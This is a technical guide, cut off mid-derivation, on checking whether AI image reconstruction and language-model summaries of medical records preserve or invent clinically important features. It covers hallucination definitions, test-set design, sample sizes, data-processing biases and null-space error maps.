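# Checking that AI-processed images and summaries keep the information people act on

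## How learned processing adds and removes features

A learned transformation is a trained model that turns data into another form for people to use. Examples include a neural network that removes noise from a scan and a language model that condenses a hospital record into a paragraph. Such systems can cut radiation dose, scanning time and reading time, but they can also add features that were never in the data or remove some that were. Anyone checking one needs to know whether the output keeps the signal, meaning the features that bear on the decision, such as a lesion in a scan or a stopped drug in a record. This already applies to ordinary equipment, since all major vendors of MRI scanners offer an AI-based way of forming the image, according to Doneva (2023) in *Opportunities, Challenges & Trends in Characterizing the Quality & Reliability*.

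Staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), writing for themselves and not the agency, have published a clear example of such a change. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, shrank CT images by a factor of four and used a network to enlarge them again. One enlarged abdominal image shows two loops of bowel where the original shows one continuous loop, and a plaque-like structure that is not in the original. Neither change is noticeable without the original for comparison. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations in medical devices*, print the same image next to a CT scan with streaks caused by a limited range of viewing angles, which a radiologist sees immediately and can explain.

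The original scan serves here as the reference, or ground truth, meaning the best available account of what is there. Like any image, it can have faults. In ordinary use there is usually no reference, because the system is meant to spare the patient the full scan.

### Why training rewards a plausible answer

Denoising starts from a complete but noisy image, such as a CT scan taken at a low X-ray dose. Developers collect pairs of noisy and clean images of the same anatomy and train a network to make its output as close as possible, on average, to the clean image.

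Reconstruction from partial measurements begins with the scanner's raw data. A CT scanner records X-ray shadows from many angles, and an MRI scanner records samples of the image's spatial frequencies. A forward model describes mathematically how an object produces these measurements, and reconstruction works back from the measurements to the object. Skipping measurements makes the scan faster, but many different objects would then produce the same data (the differences between them form the null space), and the network outputs only one of them. Developers train the network on full scans paired with copies that have some measurements removed. Enlarging a small image, as in the bowel case, is the same kind of problem, with the small image as the partial measurement.

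The prior determines the choice. It is the set of assumptions about likely objects that a method starts with before it uses the measurements. Older methods use a handwritten rule, such as a preference for smooth images, while a trained network learns its prior from its training images.

Suppose the data from twenty patients are indistinguishable at some point in the liver, but one patient has a lesion there that is 100 units brighter than its surroundings and the other nineteen have none. A network trained to minimize mean squared error gets its best possible score by putting a spot only 5 units brighter than the surroundings in all twenty images, which nearly erases the one real lesion.

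Developers who want to avoid the resulting blur often add another objective. In the bowel case, a second network learned to distinguish real scans from generated ones, and the enlarging network was penalized whenever the second network identified its output as generated. A smudge of 5 units doesn't resemble anything in a real scan, so this penalty pushes the output towards either a crisp lesion or a clean liver, and the data are not enough to determine which is right. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen and Kligvasser, 2024) proves more generally that a restoration method whose images look perfectly real has at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the restoration problem.

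A language model that summarises a text, such as a hospital record, first learns from a very large collection of text to predict how a passage continues, and a likely continuation may not be true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) relates the rate of false output to how hard it is to tell valid statements from invalid ones. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, if 20% of those in the training text appear there only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong after this first stage. The paper adds that most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model tuned to do well on tests learns to guess. Its main examples are questions answered from memory. A summariser is given the record, so the argument applies most strongly to information the record leaves out.

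Developers may then train the model on records paired with doctor-written summaries, which can include facts missing from the records because doctors know things that nobody wrote down. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) examined 100 doctor-written summaries from MIMIC, a public collection of hospital records, for such facts, and notes that they are common in practice and usually not the doctor's error. In an earlier study of hospital-course summaries, *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022), fewer than 2,000 of the reference summaries mentioned only entities (drugs, diagnoses and the like) that also appeared in the available notes. A model trained to imitate these summaries learns to add facts that its source does not contain, without the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Training on human preferences can make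 this worse because the people who rate answers often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

A prior also fits only the kind of data it was learned from. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on. Kc and colleagues trained their network on CT images processed to look smooth, and their detection method flagged more errors when they used sharper images of the same patient. Rare disease is more worrying, because even a large training set may lack examples of it. *RODS* (2025) repeats a warning from earlier work that models trained mainly on data from healthy people may erase tumours or add false lesions.

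### Added, removed and altered features

The second loop of bowel is an added feature. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2025) shows other added features, false lesions in denoised PET scans, which map a radioactive tracer in the body. Kc and colleagues reviewed MRI outputs with a medical officer and found removed features, including a small groove of the brain's surface that the network wiped out. They also report an altered feature, a patch of fat that the CT network made as dark as air. Radiologists learn to look for even small amounts of air where none belongs, so this change could mislead a diagnosis.

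It is hard to say how often learned processing adds false features in clinical use. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a learned method for accelerated MRI, as evidence that hallucinations are not rare. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, yet new artefacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences. In two patients, the new artefacts could have been mistaken for disease, but other images from the same examinations showed no lesion there. The 84.8% figure includes any new artefacts that a radiologist would recognise as such, so the share of sequences with deceptive artefacts is presumably lower.

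A fidelity score, which measures how similar an output is to a reference overall, can easily miss added or removed features. Two common scores are PSNR, which is based on mean squared error, and SSIM, which compares local structure. Both usually average over the whole image. A lesion of 100 pixels takes up 0.04% of a 512 × 512 image, so its disappearance hardly changes the average.

Text can go wrong in the same directions. Take an invented note from a hospital doctor, about a patient on the blood-thinning drug warfarin:

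> Mrs K, aged 71, came in with pneumonia and is improving on antibiotics. We stopped her warfarin on day 2 because of bleeding from the bowel. Chest CT shows a 6 mm nodule in the right lung, possibly a scar. She needs a repeat CT in 3 months.

Each of these summaries contains one fault.

| Fault | Summary | What her family doctor might do |
|---|---|---|
| False addition | Pneumonia, improving on antibiotics. Warfarin stopped for bowel bleeding; restart in one week. 6 mm right lung nodule, possibly a scar; repeat CT in 3 months. | Restart warfarin in a patient who may still bleed |
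| Omission | Pneumonia, improving on antibiotics. 6 mm right lung nodule, possibly a scar; repeat CT in 3 months. | Go on prescribing warfarin |
| Changed number | Pneumonia, improving on antibiotics. Warfarin stopped for bowel bleeding. 6 mm right lung nodule, possibly a scar; repeat CT in 12 months. | Order the scan nine months late |
| Changed certainty | Pneumonia, improving on antibiotics. Warfarin stopped for bowel bleeding. 6 mm right lung nodule, a scar; repeat CT in 3 months. | Cancel the scan as needless |

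All four summaries read well. A suspicious reader could check the restart date or the scan interval against the note, but there is nothing to check in the summary that leaves out the warfarin. For testing, an omission is a fact in the source that the decision needs and the summary leaves out. Leaving out Mrs K's age would not count for most purposes.

A statement is unsupported if the source does not back it up, whether or not it is true. "Restart in one week" is unsupported and dangerous. If a summary had added that warfarin raises the risk of bleeding, that statement would also be unsupported, even though it is correct.

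### What processing cannot add, and why it can still help

A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, limits what any of these systems can do. A patient's body produces measurements, and the network turns the measurements into an image. The network has no other contact with this patient. Whatever its image reveals about her, the measurements already revealed, if only to someone able to read them perfectly. In symbols,

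I(object; processed image) ≤ I(object; measurements),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. A network does bring knowledge from outside, but it is knowledge of other people's scans. Granstedt and colleagues make the same point about low-dose and accelerated scanning: the method makes up for lost measurements with a prior that is not specific to the person in the scanner. The inequality covers summaries as well. A model may know a great deal of medicine, and still nothing about Mrs K beyond what her record contains.

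The inequality limits what an ideal observer could extract from an image. An observer is the person or mathematical procedure that performs a task on the image, such as deciding whether a lesion is present. People fall short of that ideal, so denoising can still be useful to the radiologists who want it. *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (Lu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a quantity that counts only the information a given class of observers can use. Processing can raise this quantity even though it cannot raise the total information.

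*Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising* (2021) reports that a weak three-layer neural network, used as the observer, detected signals better in denoised images than in the noisy originals. According to the study, whether denoising helps depends on how much it damages the image statistics the observer relies on and on how close the observer already is to the ideal.

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that such a gain exists in a simple setting. A classifier assigns points to one of two classes after estimating the centre of each class by averaging labelled examples. Every dimension adds a little error to those averages, even where the classes do not differ. Projecting the points onto fewer dimensions, while keeping the direction that separates the classes, removes part of that error. With 1,000 dimensions,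 50 examples per class and centres four standard deviations apart, their approximate formula gives an error rate of about 14%, which falls to about 4% after a projection to 100 dimensions. A classifier using the true centres would misclassify 2.3% of points with or without the projection.

Processing helps only if it keeps the information the reader needs to tell cases apart. A denoiser can remove faint lesions along with the noise, and nothing in its training prevents this. Summaries of medical records carry a similar risk. A doctor with ten minutes can't read a record of several hundred pages, so a short summary that says warfarin was stopped may be more useful to her than the full record, even though the record contains more. A summary that omits this may be worse than none if she would otherwise have checked the drug chart.

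### Disputed meanings of "hallucination"

Most of this literature calls such errors hallucinations, but researchers disagree about what the word covers. Xia and colleagues report that in medical imaging some researchers count only additions, while others also count removals. They count only additions, and class a lesion that the network replaced with normal tissue as a general error. One of their own examples, a denoised scan with "false negative perfusion", fits this definition poorly, because "false negative" would usually mean a missed defect. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) also limits the term to content that the method introduced or substantially amplified, so blurring and missing texture need not qualify. Kc and colleagues count both additions and removals. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026), which deals with models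 that write reports on images, includes wrong measurements, findings placed on the wrong side of the body and omitted findings.

Granstedt and colleagues instead define a hallucination as an error plausible enough to fool the user, whether impactful or benign. This definition captures what is new about the danger, but it makes whether an error counts as a hallucination depend on the user. For example, a false diagnosis in a summary may fool everyone except the doctor who knows the patient well.

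For text summaries, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) calls a hallucination intrinsic when the summary distorts something in the source and extrinsic when it adds something that can't be inferred from the source. Mrs K's 12-month scan is an intrinsic hallucination, and her restarted warfarin is an extrinsic one. Leaving the warfarin out is neither, so counting hallucinations by these definitions would miss it.

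Papers also disagree about how much inference a summary may contain, and a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows how much was allowed. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) rejects significant outside knowledge, even when true, unless the patient's notes entail it. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), from the company Augnito, objects that clinical notes are supposed to interpret. For example, a doctor who hears about burning stomach pain and months of daily ibuprofen writes down a suspected ulcer, even if nobody mentioned one. The company had a language model grade machine-written notes on 100 consultations. The mean hallucination rate was 35% when the grader accepted only explicit statements and 9% when it accepted medically reasonable inferences. Human annotators found a rate of 10%, but the similar averages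 do not show that they and the grader objected to the same statements.

Here the word means a plausible but false feature of an output. "Added feature" or "removed feature" replaces it wherever the difference matters. For summaries, "omission" and "unsupported statement" mean the same as in Mrs K's case.

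## Deciding what must survive and building a test set

For every system, someone has to decide which features must survive, and should write them down before anyone looks at an output. Once people have seen the outputs, it is too easy to decide that whatever the system lost was unimportant.

### The specification

The document can be short. It covers the decision the output supports, the smallest or rarest feature that would change that decision, the harm from removing a real feature or adding a false one, and what people would use without the system. The table shows these entries for two invented cases.

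| Entry | Denoised low-dose CT of the liver | Summary of a hospital stay |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to order a biopsy | Which drugs to go on prescribing, which tests to book |
| Smallest or rarest feature that would change it | A 5 mm lesion, 20 units darker than the liver around it | One line in the notes that stops a drug |
| Harm if it disappears | A cancer grows until the next scan | The patient keeps taking a dangerous drug |
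| Harm if a false one appears | A needless biopsy | The patient goes without a drug she needs |
| Alternative | A scan at the standard dose, or the noisy scan as it is | Ten minutes with the full record, or a colleague's summary |

A requirement to preserve "a small lesion" would be too vague to test. Whether a lesion shows up on CT depends on both its size and its contrast, measured in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale with water at 0 and air at −1,000. The FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* describes a test object with four faint discs: 3 mm wide at 14 HU, 5 mm at 7 HU, 7 mm at 5 HU and 10 mm at 3 HU. A specification also needs to give the lesion's size and contrast, and a radiologist needs to confirm that such a lesion would matter. Developers often skip this step. The European Society of Radiology's *Complexities of deep learning-based undersampled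 MR image reconstruction* reports that much of the research scores overall image quality and neglects the task the images are meant for.

Added and removed features need separate entries because a system may be good at avoiding one but not the other. *Diffusion Probabilistic Generative Models for Accelerated, in-NICU Permanent Magnet Neonatal MRI* (2025), a study of faster scans for newborns in intensive care, asked readers about both. The method rarely removed structure, but it added slight structure in a small percentage of cases. The study did not compare diagnoses, so it can't show whether the additions would have mattered. Doneva also asks whether people would recognise an artefact or mistake it for anatomy or disease. A convincing false lesion may lead to a biopsy rather than the repeat scan that an obvious streak might prompt.

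What counts as passing depends on what people would use instead of the AI tool. The FDA's method allows two comparisons with filtered back projection, a standard way of computing CT images without a trained network. A tester can run both methods at the same dose, or run the new method at a low dose and the old one at a higher dose. Only the second comparison supports a claim that a hospital could lower the dose. Summaries written by people also leave things out. A summariser that misses one stopped drug in 100 is better than a tired colleague who misses three, but worse than a drug chart that shows them all.

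It also helps to write down how strong a claim the test is meant to support. *Issues and Challenges in Applications of Artificial Intelligence to Nuclear Medicine* (2022) describes the RELAINCE guidelines, which distinguish claims about proof of concept, performance on a technical task, clinical efficacy and effectiveness after deployment. A good result on a few test objects supports only a claim of one of the first two kinds.

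### Where the reference comes from

For a fast scan, the most direct reference is a slow, fully sampled scan of the same patient. The slow scan also has noise, and the patient may move during it. It shows only what the scanner can detect, so a shadow on it may or may not be cancer.

Biopsy or later follow-up can settle that question, but only for some patients. Rotkopf, Schlimbach and colleagues (2026) started with a public collection of 300 breast MRI examinations in *Robustness of breast lesion segmentation under MRI undersampling*, but only 63 had both a confirmed cancer and a radiologist's outline of every visible lesion. Doctors take biopsies where something looks suspicious, so a cancer that nobody could see on the original scan rarely enters such a set. Follow-up catches some of these cancers months later, when it may be unclear whether they were present at the original scan.

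A physical phantom avoids the uncertainty because its builder knows what is inside. The FDA's discs sit in a cylinder of material that absorbs X-rays like water. The phantom's weakness is its smooth background. Many denoising methods treat smooth regions differently from textured ones, and noise is much easier to remove from an image of water than from one of a liver. *Protocol Optimization* (2021) describes an example from statistical iterative reconstruction, an earlier family of noise-reducing methods that vendors began to sell in 2009. Reports from water phantoms claimed noise reductions of about 75%, but when radiologists made large dose cuts in routine abdominal scans, lesions became harder to detect. The FDA warns that a dose reduction established with its phantom does not transfer directly to clinical tasks on specific patients.

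Bellmann, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT*, made more realistic phantoms from a neck CT of a 22-year-old woman. They simulated a lesion by subtracting 30 HU from a circle 1 cm wide at one of eight positions, and printed the results in a material that blocks X-rays. This gave them eight phantoms with a lesion and one without. Earlier studies with uniform phantoms had found that detection depended on dose. With the printed necks and a learned reconstruction, cutting the dose to a tenth made no significant difference to detection, and Bellmann and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the more realistic set-up. A limitation is that all nine phantoms copy the same woman's neck.

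Simulated objects cost less than physical ones and are easier to vary. The FDA offers virtual phantoms in sizes from a small newborn to a large adult. However, its simulated CT scanner uses a point-like X-ray source with a single energy and doesn't model scattered radiation. The agency recommends that developers always confirm their conclusions with physical scans.

Testers can also insert a known signal into a real patient's data. They must do this before processing, because adding a lesion to the finished image wouldn't test whether the network would have kept it. The platform in *LesionStudio* (2026) therefore starts with a lesion drawn in the image, calculates what it would have added to the raw PET data, and reconstructs the combined data. *Iterative PET Image Reconstruction Using Convolutional Neural Network Representation* (2017) used inserted lesions because its six patients' scans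 had no ground truth. It reconstructed the data with and without each lesion, then subtracted one image from the other to isolate what the method had kept of the lesion.

*Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (2026) gives a protocol in enough detail to copy. The lesion is a soft round blob,

lesion image = clip(original + c · exp(−d² / 2s²)),

where c is the contrast, d the distance from the centre and s the width. "Clip" cuts off values outside the allowed brightness range. With four widths and two contrasts there are eight types of lesion. For each type the protocol

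1. puts a blob at a random place near the centre of each of 200 test images,
2. simulates CT measurements from 20 angles, once with the blob and once without, with fresh noise each time,
3. reconstructs both and checks whether the lesion measure is higher in the image that has the blob, and
4. counts false lesions in the reconstruction without the blob. A false lesion is a spot at least half as strong as the real blob would be, with nothing comparable in the original within 2 pixels.

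A blob added to an area already at full brightness disappears when the pixel values are clipped. The protocol excludes these cases for every method, so that no method is penalized for losing a lesion that was never in the image. This leaves 157 to 197 images per type.

Real tumours are irregular in shape, and they push aside or invade the tissue around them. *LesionStudio* partly addresses this by offering lesion shapes taken from patients as well as spheres. Another problem arises if developers also train the network on inserted lesions, as in the 2017 PET study. Its test lesions were 12.8 mm wide and its training lesions 12.8 to 22.4 mm, so the test could not show what happens to a lesion unlike any in training.

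When the true answer is unknown and a known one can't be inserted, repeated independent measurements give a partial reference. Cryo-electron microscopy, which combines very noisy pictures of thousands of frozen copies of a molecule into a three-dimensional map, relies heavily on such measurements. In the standard procedure described in *Validation tests for cryo-EM maps using an independent particle set*, researchers divide the pictures into two sets, build a map from each, and measure how well the maps correlate at increasingly fine detail. The resolution is the level of detail at which the correlation drops below a fixed threshold, usually 0.143 or 0.5. *Real space in cryo-EM* stresses that the two sets must be processed separately throughout, because noise that gets into a shared step looks like signal in both maps.

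Sorzano, Jiménez-Moreno and colleagues (2022), in *On bias, variance, overfitting, gold standard and consensus in single-particle analysis*, write the reconstructed map as

reconstructed map = true structure + bias + random error.

The random error normally shrinks as the number of pictures grows, and it differs between the halves, so comparing the two half-maps exposes it. A bias from a wrong assumption or a software bug can be the same in both halves, so the maps can agree on a false feature. A learned prior is an assumption of this kind. If a network tends to draw a loop where its training data often had one, it may well draw one in each half-map. In April 2026 a microscopist asked colleagues on a mailing list how to prove that a loop is real if it appears only after such processing. He had separate evidence from protein chemistry and wondered what people do without it. In a reply, *Looking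 for feedback on deep learning-based post-processing*, Schmid (2026) says he regards an AI-generated map as an interpretation and wants researchers to show it next to the map computed from the data alone and discuss the differences.

For a summary, the reference is the complete set of source documents: notes, drug chart, test results and letters. The tester also needs to keep a copy of what the system received. If only the drug chart records that Mrs K's warfarin was stopped, and the hospital never fed the chart to the system, the omission isn't the summariser's error, but her family doctor will still keep prescribing the drug. The tester can check the model by comparing the summary with the system's input, but checking the whole service requires a comparison with the full record. The record can also be wrong or contradict itself, so clinicians have to mark the key facts before anyone sees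 a summary. A doctor's own summary is a poor reference because it may include information that isn't in the record.

### Leaks and processed references

A test case leaks when it, or something nearly identical, was in the training data. Neighbouring slices of one scan look almost the same, and a hospital note often repeats paragraphs from the patient's previous stay. The breast MRI collection has 300 examinations of 284 women, so a random split by examination could put the same woman in both the training and test sets. Rotkopf and colleagues split by patient. Public text carries an extra risk because it may have been used in the first stage of a language model's training, and few developers can rule this out. Trying twenty settings and keeping the one with the best test score also uses the test set for training, so a third set of cases is needed only for tuning.

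Processed references are harder to spot. According to the Cockrell School of Engineering at the University of Texas, one group of researchers could not replicate the promising results of an imaging study, and realised after several months that someone had processed the study's image data beforehand. Efrat Shimron and her colleagues Tamir, Wang and Lustig (2021), in *Subtle Data Crimes*, then deliberately spoiled raw MRI data to measure the effect.

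Many scanners pad the measured frequency samples with zeros before forming the image, which adds pixels but no detail. When the image is later shared in a public database, a developer may calculate frequency samples from it, treat them as a full scan and delete most of them to imitate a fast one. The usual deletion patterns keep more samples near the centre, which is where all the measured samples are after padding. With twofold padding, the default in many scanners, a pattern that keeps 17% of all samples keeps 24% or 38% of the measured ones, depending on how strongly it favours the centre. The developer then reports a sixfold acceleration, but the test used an acceleration of only 4.1 or 2.6.

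Tamir and colleagues trained and tested three methods, including a neural network, on padded and unpadded versions of the same knee scans. Twofold padding lowered the error by 26% to 42%. It also made a knee abnormality easier to see, so the misleading improvement extends to the features a specification is meant to protect. In a second experiment, they compressed the images as JPEG files. At the default quality, the network's error was 30% lower than without compression, although the reconstructions looked alike. Stronger compression lowered the error further but made the images visibly worse. Compression also removes detail from the reference, so the network doesn't have to recover that detail, and a score comparing its output with the reference can't reflect the loss. *Implicit data crimes*, the version published in 2022, puts the artificial improvement at up to 48%.

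MRI data that look fully sampled may include estimates from software, which uses the differences between a scanner's receiver coils to fill in samples the scanner skipped. In *Parallel Imaging Reconstruction in Public Datasets Biases Downstream Analysis*, Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir (2024) removed samples from complete scans, filled the gaps in this way, and then used the result as the reference for a second round of removal. The measured error was unrealistically low, and it dropped to exactly zero when both rounds removed the same samples.

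Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir (2025), in *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes*, explain the zero. Let W(A, B) be the weights with which the software calculates the samples at positions B from those at positions A. Call the positions that the scanner really measured P, those that the tester keeps R, and the full grid F. The error that the test reports depends on

ΔW = W(P, R) · W(R, F) − W(P, F).

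If R equals P, the first factor changes nothing and the two terms cancel, apart from small effects of regularisation. The test then shows no error, regardless of what the patient looks like. The analysis covers linear methods and the experiments use a simulated object of only 32 × 32 pixels, so they do not show how large the effect is for a neural network. Filled-in data cause visible stripes in a plot of the frequency samples.

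Deleting samples from a finished scan is also different from scanning faster. In many MRI sequences, each measurement changes the magnetisation that the next one detects, so skipping some measurements alters the rest. Rajput, Weinmueller and colleagues (2024), in *Death by Retrospective Undersampling*, simulated both methods on digital brains at fivefold acceleration. A network trained on full scans with samples deleted had an error of 0.0035 on data of the same kind and 0.0144 on simulated fast scans. Training on data that included the physical effects of faster scanning largely solved the problem.

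*Validation and Generalizability of Self-Supervised Image Reconstruction Methods for Undersampled MRI* (2022) found the same kind of gap. Truly accelerated scans showed spatial distortions and local changes in contrast that did not appear in the thinned-out scans used to imitate them. The methods still ranked the same. Thinned-out scans may therefore be good enough for choosing between methods, but the error measured on them should not be promised to a hospital.

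Developers still use simulated measurements because real ones are scarce. *No Image, No Problem* (2026) generated them from 42,000 finished heart scans and explains that no open collection of labelled raw data is that large. In CT, *The LoDoPaB-CT Dataset* (2019) uses processed and filtered chest images as ground truth and simulates the X-ray measurements from them. According to *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025), common sources of biased evaluation include compressed images, images that merge all coils, and images with the phase removed.

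The size of the bias varies. Rotkopf and colleagues trained networks to outline breast tumours, once on measured frequency data and once on data recalculated from finished images of the same patients. They scored the overlap with the radiologist's outline from 0 to 1. At 16-fold acceleration, their new network scored 0.28 on the recalculated data and 0.23 on the measured data, while a conventional network scored 0.05 and 0.07 respectively. Recalculated data inflated the score of one network but not the other, so a tester can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount. It is safer to ask for the raw files and their processing history, and to acquire at least a small set of scans at the faster speed.

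### How many cases

If the system fails on a fraction p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this chance first falls below 5% at 299 cases, so a tester who sees no failures in 299 cases can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For other small rates, the number of cases needed is roughly 3/p.

Even a system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half what the claim allows, has only a 22% chance of passing this test. A plan that tolerates one failure needs 473 cases, and the tester has to choose it in advance, because adding cases after a failure until the system passes invalidates the calculation. Small sets can't support strong claims. Finding no failures among the 63 confirmed breast cancers would only put the failure rate below 4.6%.

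The cases also have to be independent. The large knee experiment in *Subtle Data Crimes* tested 122 slices, but they came from seven people. Each reader in the study by Bellmann and colleagues saw 936 images that all showed anatomically the same neck. Testing many images from so few people can measure precisely how a method handles noise, but it provides very little evidence of how the method handles other patients.

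The calculation must count only patients who have the critical feature. If 2% of patients have a liver lesion, a system that erases 40% of lesions fails on only 0.8% of all patients, and so meets an overall limit of 1%. To show that it erases fewer than 1% of lesions, the tester needs 299 patients with a lesion. A random sample of 14,950 patients (299/0.02) would include that many on average, but to be 95% sure of getting 299, the tester should plan for about 16,400. Few hospitals can establish a trustworthy reference for that many patients.

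The usual solution is enrichment, deliberately collecting cases that have the feature. A set of 299 patients with lesions and 299 without can test for removed lesions in the first group and false ones in the second. The two rates apply to ordinary use as long as each group resembles the patients the system will meet, but a rate that combines the groups doesn't, because it depends on how common lesions are. If the system erases 10% of real lesions and adds a false one in 3% of patients without any, the combined error rate is 6.5% in this set but close to 3% where lesions are rare.

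| | Half the patients have a lesion | 2% of patients have a lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a failure | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| Visible lesions that are real | 97% | 38% |

In the enriched set, almost every lesion in the output is real. In the clinic most would be false, though nothing about the system has changed. The tester can recover the overall failure rate by weighting the groups with their true shares,

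failure rate = share with lesion × removal rate + share without lesion × addition rate,

which here gives 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 3% = 3.1%.

Weighting can't fix a group of test cases that are too easy. Confirmed cancers tend to be the ones that someone could already see. Searching hospital records for the word "stopped" finds Mrs K but misses the patient whose doctor wrote "holding warfarin, bleeding", and a summariser may well have trouble with the same wording. A tester can get some idea of how much the search misses by having clinicians read a few hundred random records in full and counting the stopped drugs it didn't find.

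## Working out what the measurements can determine

Testing a network on 299 patients with lesions can show how often it erases a lesion, but not whether the measurements held enough evidence for any network to keep it. A tester can often work that out from the forward model before collecting any cases.

### A two-pixel scanner

The usual way to write a forward model is

y = f(x) + e,

where x is the object, f is what the scanner does to it, e is noise and y is the measurements. Imagine an image with two pixels and a noiseless scanner that records only their sum. The true image is (10, 0), so the measurement is 10. A network returns (2, 8). These pixels also add up to 10, so the output fits the data perfectly, although most of the brightness is in the wrong place.

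The null space of this scanner contains every change that keeps the sum of the two pixels the same, such as adding 3 to one pixel and subtracting 3 from the other. Any image can be split into a measured part, which spreads the sum evenly over both pixels, and a null part, which is the remainder.

| | Image | Measured part | Null part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | (10, 0) | (5, 5) | (5, −5) |
| Network's output | (2, 8) | (5, 5) | (−3, 3) |
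| Error (output minus truth) | (−8, 8) | (0, 0) | (−8, 8) |

The error lies entirely in the null space, so no comparison with the scanner's data could reveal it. The measurement determined the component (5, 5), and the component (−3, 3) came from the network's prior.

For a simple MRI scanner with one receiver coil, a computer can find the measured part by filling the skipped frequency samples with zeros and transforming the result back into an image. The null space consists of the patterns made up only of skipped frequencies. A small lesion contains many frequencies, so the measurements usually capture only part of it.

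### Hallucination maps

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, used this split to map the errors that come from the prior. Real scanners add a complication, because some patterns change the measurements so little that noise swamps them. The method therefore uses a truncated pseudoinverse, a way of inverting the forward model that ignores every pattern to which the scanner responds more weakly than a chosen threshold. Those patterns count as part of the null space. To map one reconstruction, the tester

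1. applies the truncated pseudoinverse to the measurements, which gives an image made without any prior, (5, 5) in the example,
2. splits both the reconstruction and the true object into measured and null parts,
3. subtracts the pseudoinverse image from the reconstruction's measured part to get the measurement-space map,
4. subtracts the true null part from the reconstruction's null part, and sets the result to zero wherever the reconstruction's null part is zero, to get the null-space map, and
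5. filters the null-space map to keep only features that matter for the task.

For the output (2, 8), the measurement-space map is (0, 0) and the null-space map is (−8, 8). If the network had returned (2, 9), the maps would be (0.5, 0.5) and (−8.5, 8.5). A tester can compute the measurement-space map for any patient because it doesn't require the true object. Developers can remove most of the errors it shows by forcing the output to fit the data. A convincing false lesion would appear in the null-space map, which can be computed only when the true object is known.

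Setting pixels to zero in step 4 means that the pseudoinverse image (5, 5) has no hallucinations by definition, because no prior went into it, even though both of its pixels are wrong. Bhadra and colleagues acknowledge that such an image can still have artefacts, so a blank map does not prove that a lesion survived.

They tried the maps on a simulated single-coil MRI scanner that skipped two thirds of the samples. A U-Net, a common type of image network, was trained on 2,500 adult brain images. They compared it with total variation, a hand-designed rule that penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and with an untrained network fitted to each scan separately. In the regions the maps flagged, the U-Net's median SSIM was 0.84 for adults but 0.75 for children with epilepsy who had undergone brain surgery. Total variation scored 0.71 for the adults and 0.73 for the children, and the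 untrained network scored 0.73 and 0.76. The children's images also came from different scanners, so the drop is not due to anatomy alone.

The simulation included phase errors to imitate a scanner that doesn't quite match its forward model. In one example, these errors produced the same false structure with all three methods. The structure appeared in an ordinary error map but not in the filtered null-space map, because no prior had caused it. Leaving out such errors helps a developer work out what to fix. But a false structure misleads a radiologist equally whatever its cause, so a tester needs the ordinary error map as well.

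The filter in step 5 also needs care. The study's filter blurred the map, kept values above the 95th percentile and deleted connected areas of fewer than 100 pixels. A percentile is relative, so this filter can flag regions even in a nearly perfect image. Its size limit would also delete an 80-pixel lesion. Bhadra and colleagues present the filter only as a simple example.

The tester also needs the system matrix, the forward model written as a table of numbers. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* notes that the standard decomposition of this matrix may be infeasible for large problems, and points to iterative and randomised approximations. *CHEM* (2025), which uses wavelets to look for hallucinated texture, notes that hallucination maps rely on an explicitly known scanner model.

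### Feasible sets

Iagaru and colleagues avoid the need for the true object by considering every object that could have produced the measurements. They call this the feasible set,

F(y) = all realistic objects x for which y − f(x) is small enough to be noise.

The diameter of a feasible set is the largest distance between two of its members. Suppose brightness in the two-pixel example can't be negative. The feasible set for a sum of 10 runs from (10, 0) to (0, 10), and its diameter is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1. Any single output must be at least about 7.1 from one of the two ends. The output (5, 5) is about 7.1 from both, while (2, 8) is 2.8 from one end and 11.3 from the other. If noise could shift the sum by up to 1, the set would extend to (11, 0) and (0, 11), and its diameter would be about 15.6.

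Some measurements leave more room for error than others. If no pixel can be brighter than 10, a noiseless sum of 2 gives a diameter of 2.8, while a sum of 20 gives a diameter of 0 because both pixels must be 10. The worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter over all possible measurements, which is 14.1 here. Every method, trained or not, has a worst error of at least half the worst-case kernel size.

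### Why some false details are unavoidable

Suppose the scanned object x lacks some detail. In the definition that Iagaru and colleagues use, a method hallucinates the detail at size η if

distance(output, x + detail) ≤ η ≤ distance(output, x).

The object with the detail must also be realistic, the inequality must hold for all the noise under consideration, and the method must return exactly x + detail for at least some of that noise. The output then resembles a plausible patient other than the one in the scanner.

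If the method's outputs always fit the data, such a detail can change the measurements by at most 2ε, because both the output and the true object agree with the measurements to within the noise level ε.

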